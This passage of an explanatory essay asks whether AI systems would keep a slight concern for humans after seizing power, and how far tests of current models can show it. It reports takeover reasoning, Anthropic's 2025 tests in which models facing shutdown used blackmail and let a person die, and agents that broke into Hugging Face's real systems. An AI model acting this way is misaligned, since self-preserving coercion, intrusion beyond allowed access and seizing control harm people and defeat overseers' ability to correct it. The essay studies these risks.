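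Soares is persuasive about the full range of human kindness, including tact, fairness and forgiveness, but less so about the much simpler wish that people not die. An AI could get most of the details of kindness wrong and still have that wish, and it would almost certainly understand what death is. A more serious risk is that further training would weaken or change its concern. Christiano himself accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a real disadvantage. Training an AI to make money or win conflicts could do this without anyone intending it.

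Human writing also records much cruelty. AnthonyC, another contributor to the 2024 discussion, notes that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of ordinary people followed each of them. Most people are kind mainly to those they count as their own. An AI that inherited this pattern might be generous to other AIs and give humans no more thought than many people give to insects.

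An AI that cared strongly about people would not seize power, but one that cared slightly might. Some people think a takeover would itself be evidence of indifference, but letting people keep control could require an AI to give up almost everything it wanted, whereas letting them live might require it to give up only a billionth of that. An AI could have a thousand times the concern needed to spare people and still not nearly enough to leave them in charge.

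### What tests of current models can show

Researchers can study a model's values by asking it to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and working out how much weight it gives each outcome. They can also give it a task and see whether it will harm someone to succeed. Neither method could rule out a concern for humans as small as one part in a billion. A model that put its task first in 10,000 tests might still spare people if doing so barely hindered the task, and few tests include that choice.

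Signs of more than slight concern are much easier to find. Current models often refuse harmful requests when complying would be simpler, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about cancer research. If an AI with these inclinations took over and kept them, people would probably survive. But a model can give the right answer because training taught it what to say, and it gives up nothing by choosing that answer in a questionnaire.

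Tests in which the model has something to lose are less encouraging. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested leading models in invented scenarios where they faced being shut down or replaced. Many used blackmail, and in a more extreme version some let a person die. The scenarios were contrived, and the models may have treated them as fiction, but the results suggest that a model that usually behaves well can do harm when it has a strong reason to.

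The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting on real systems, and ethical concerns rarely stopped them. One agent continued the attack but would not delete or reboot the company's machines. It behaved roughly as a slightly caring AI would, taking what it wanted but avoiding some of the damage when it could do so with little sacrifice.

One agent's restraint is weak evidence that its successors will be restrained. No test can yet put a model in the situation that matters, where it has already won, no longer needs people and expects no punishment. Developers could learn more by checking whether a model's concern for humans survives further training on competitive tasks, and whether it still spares outsiders when it believes nobody is watching.
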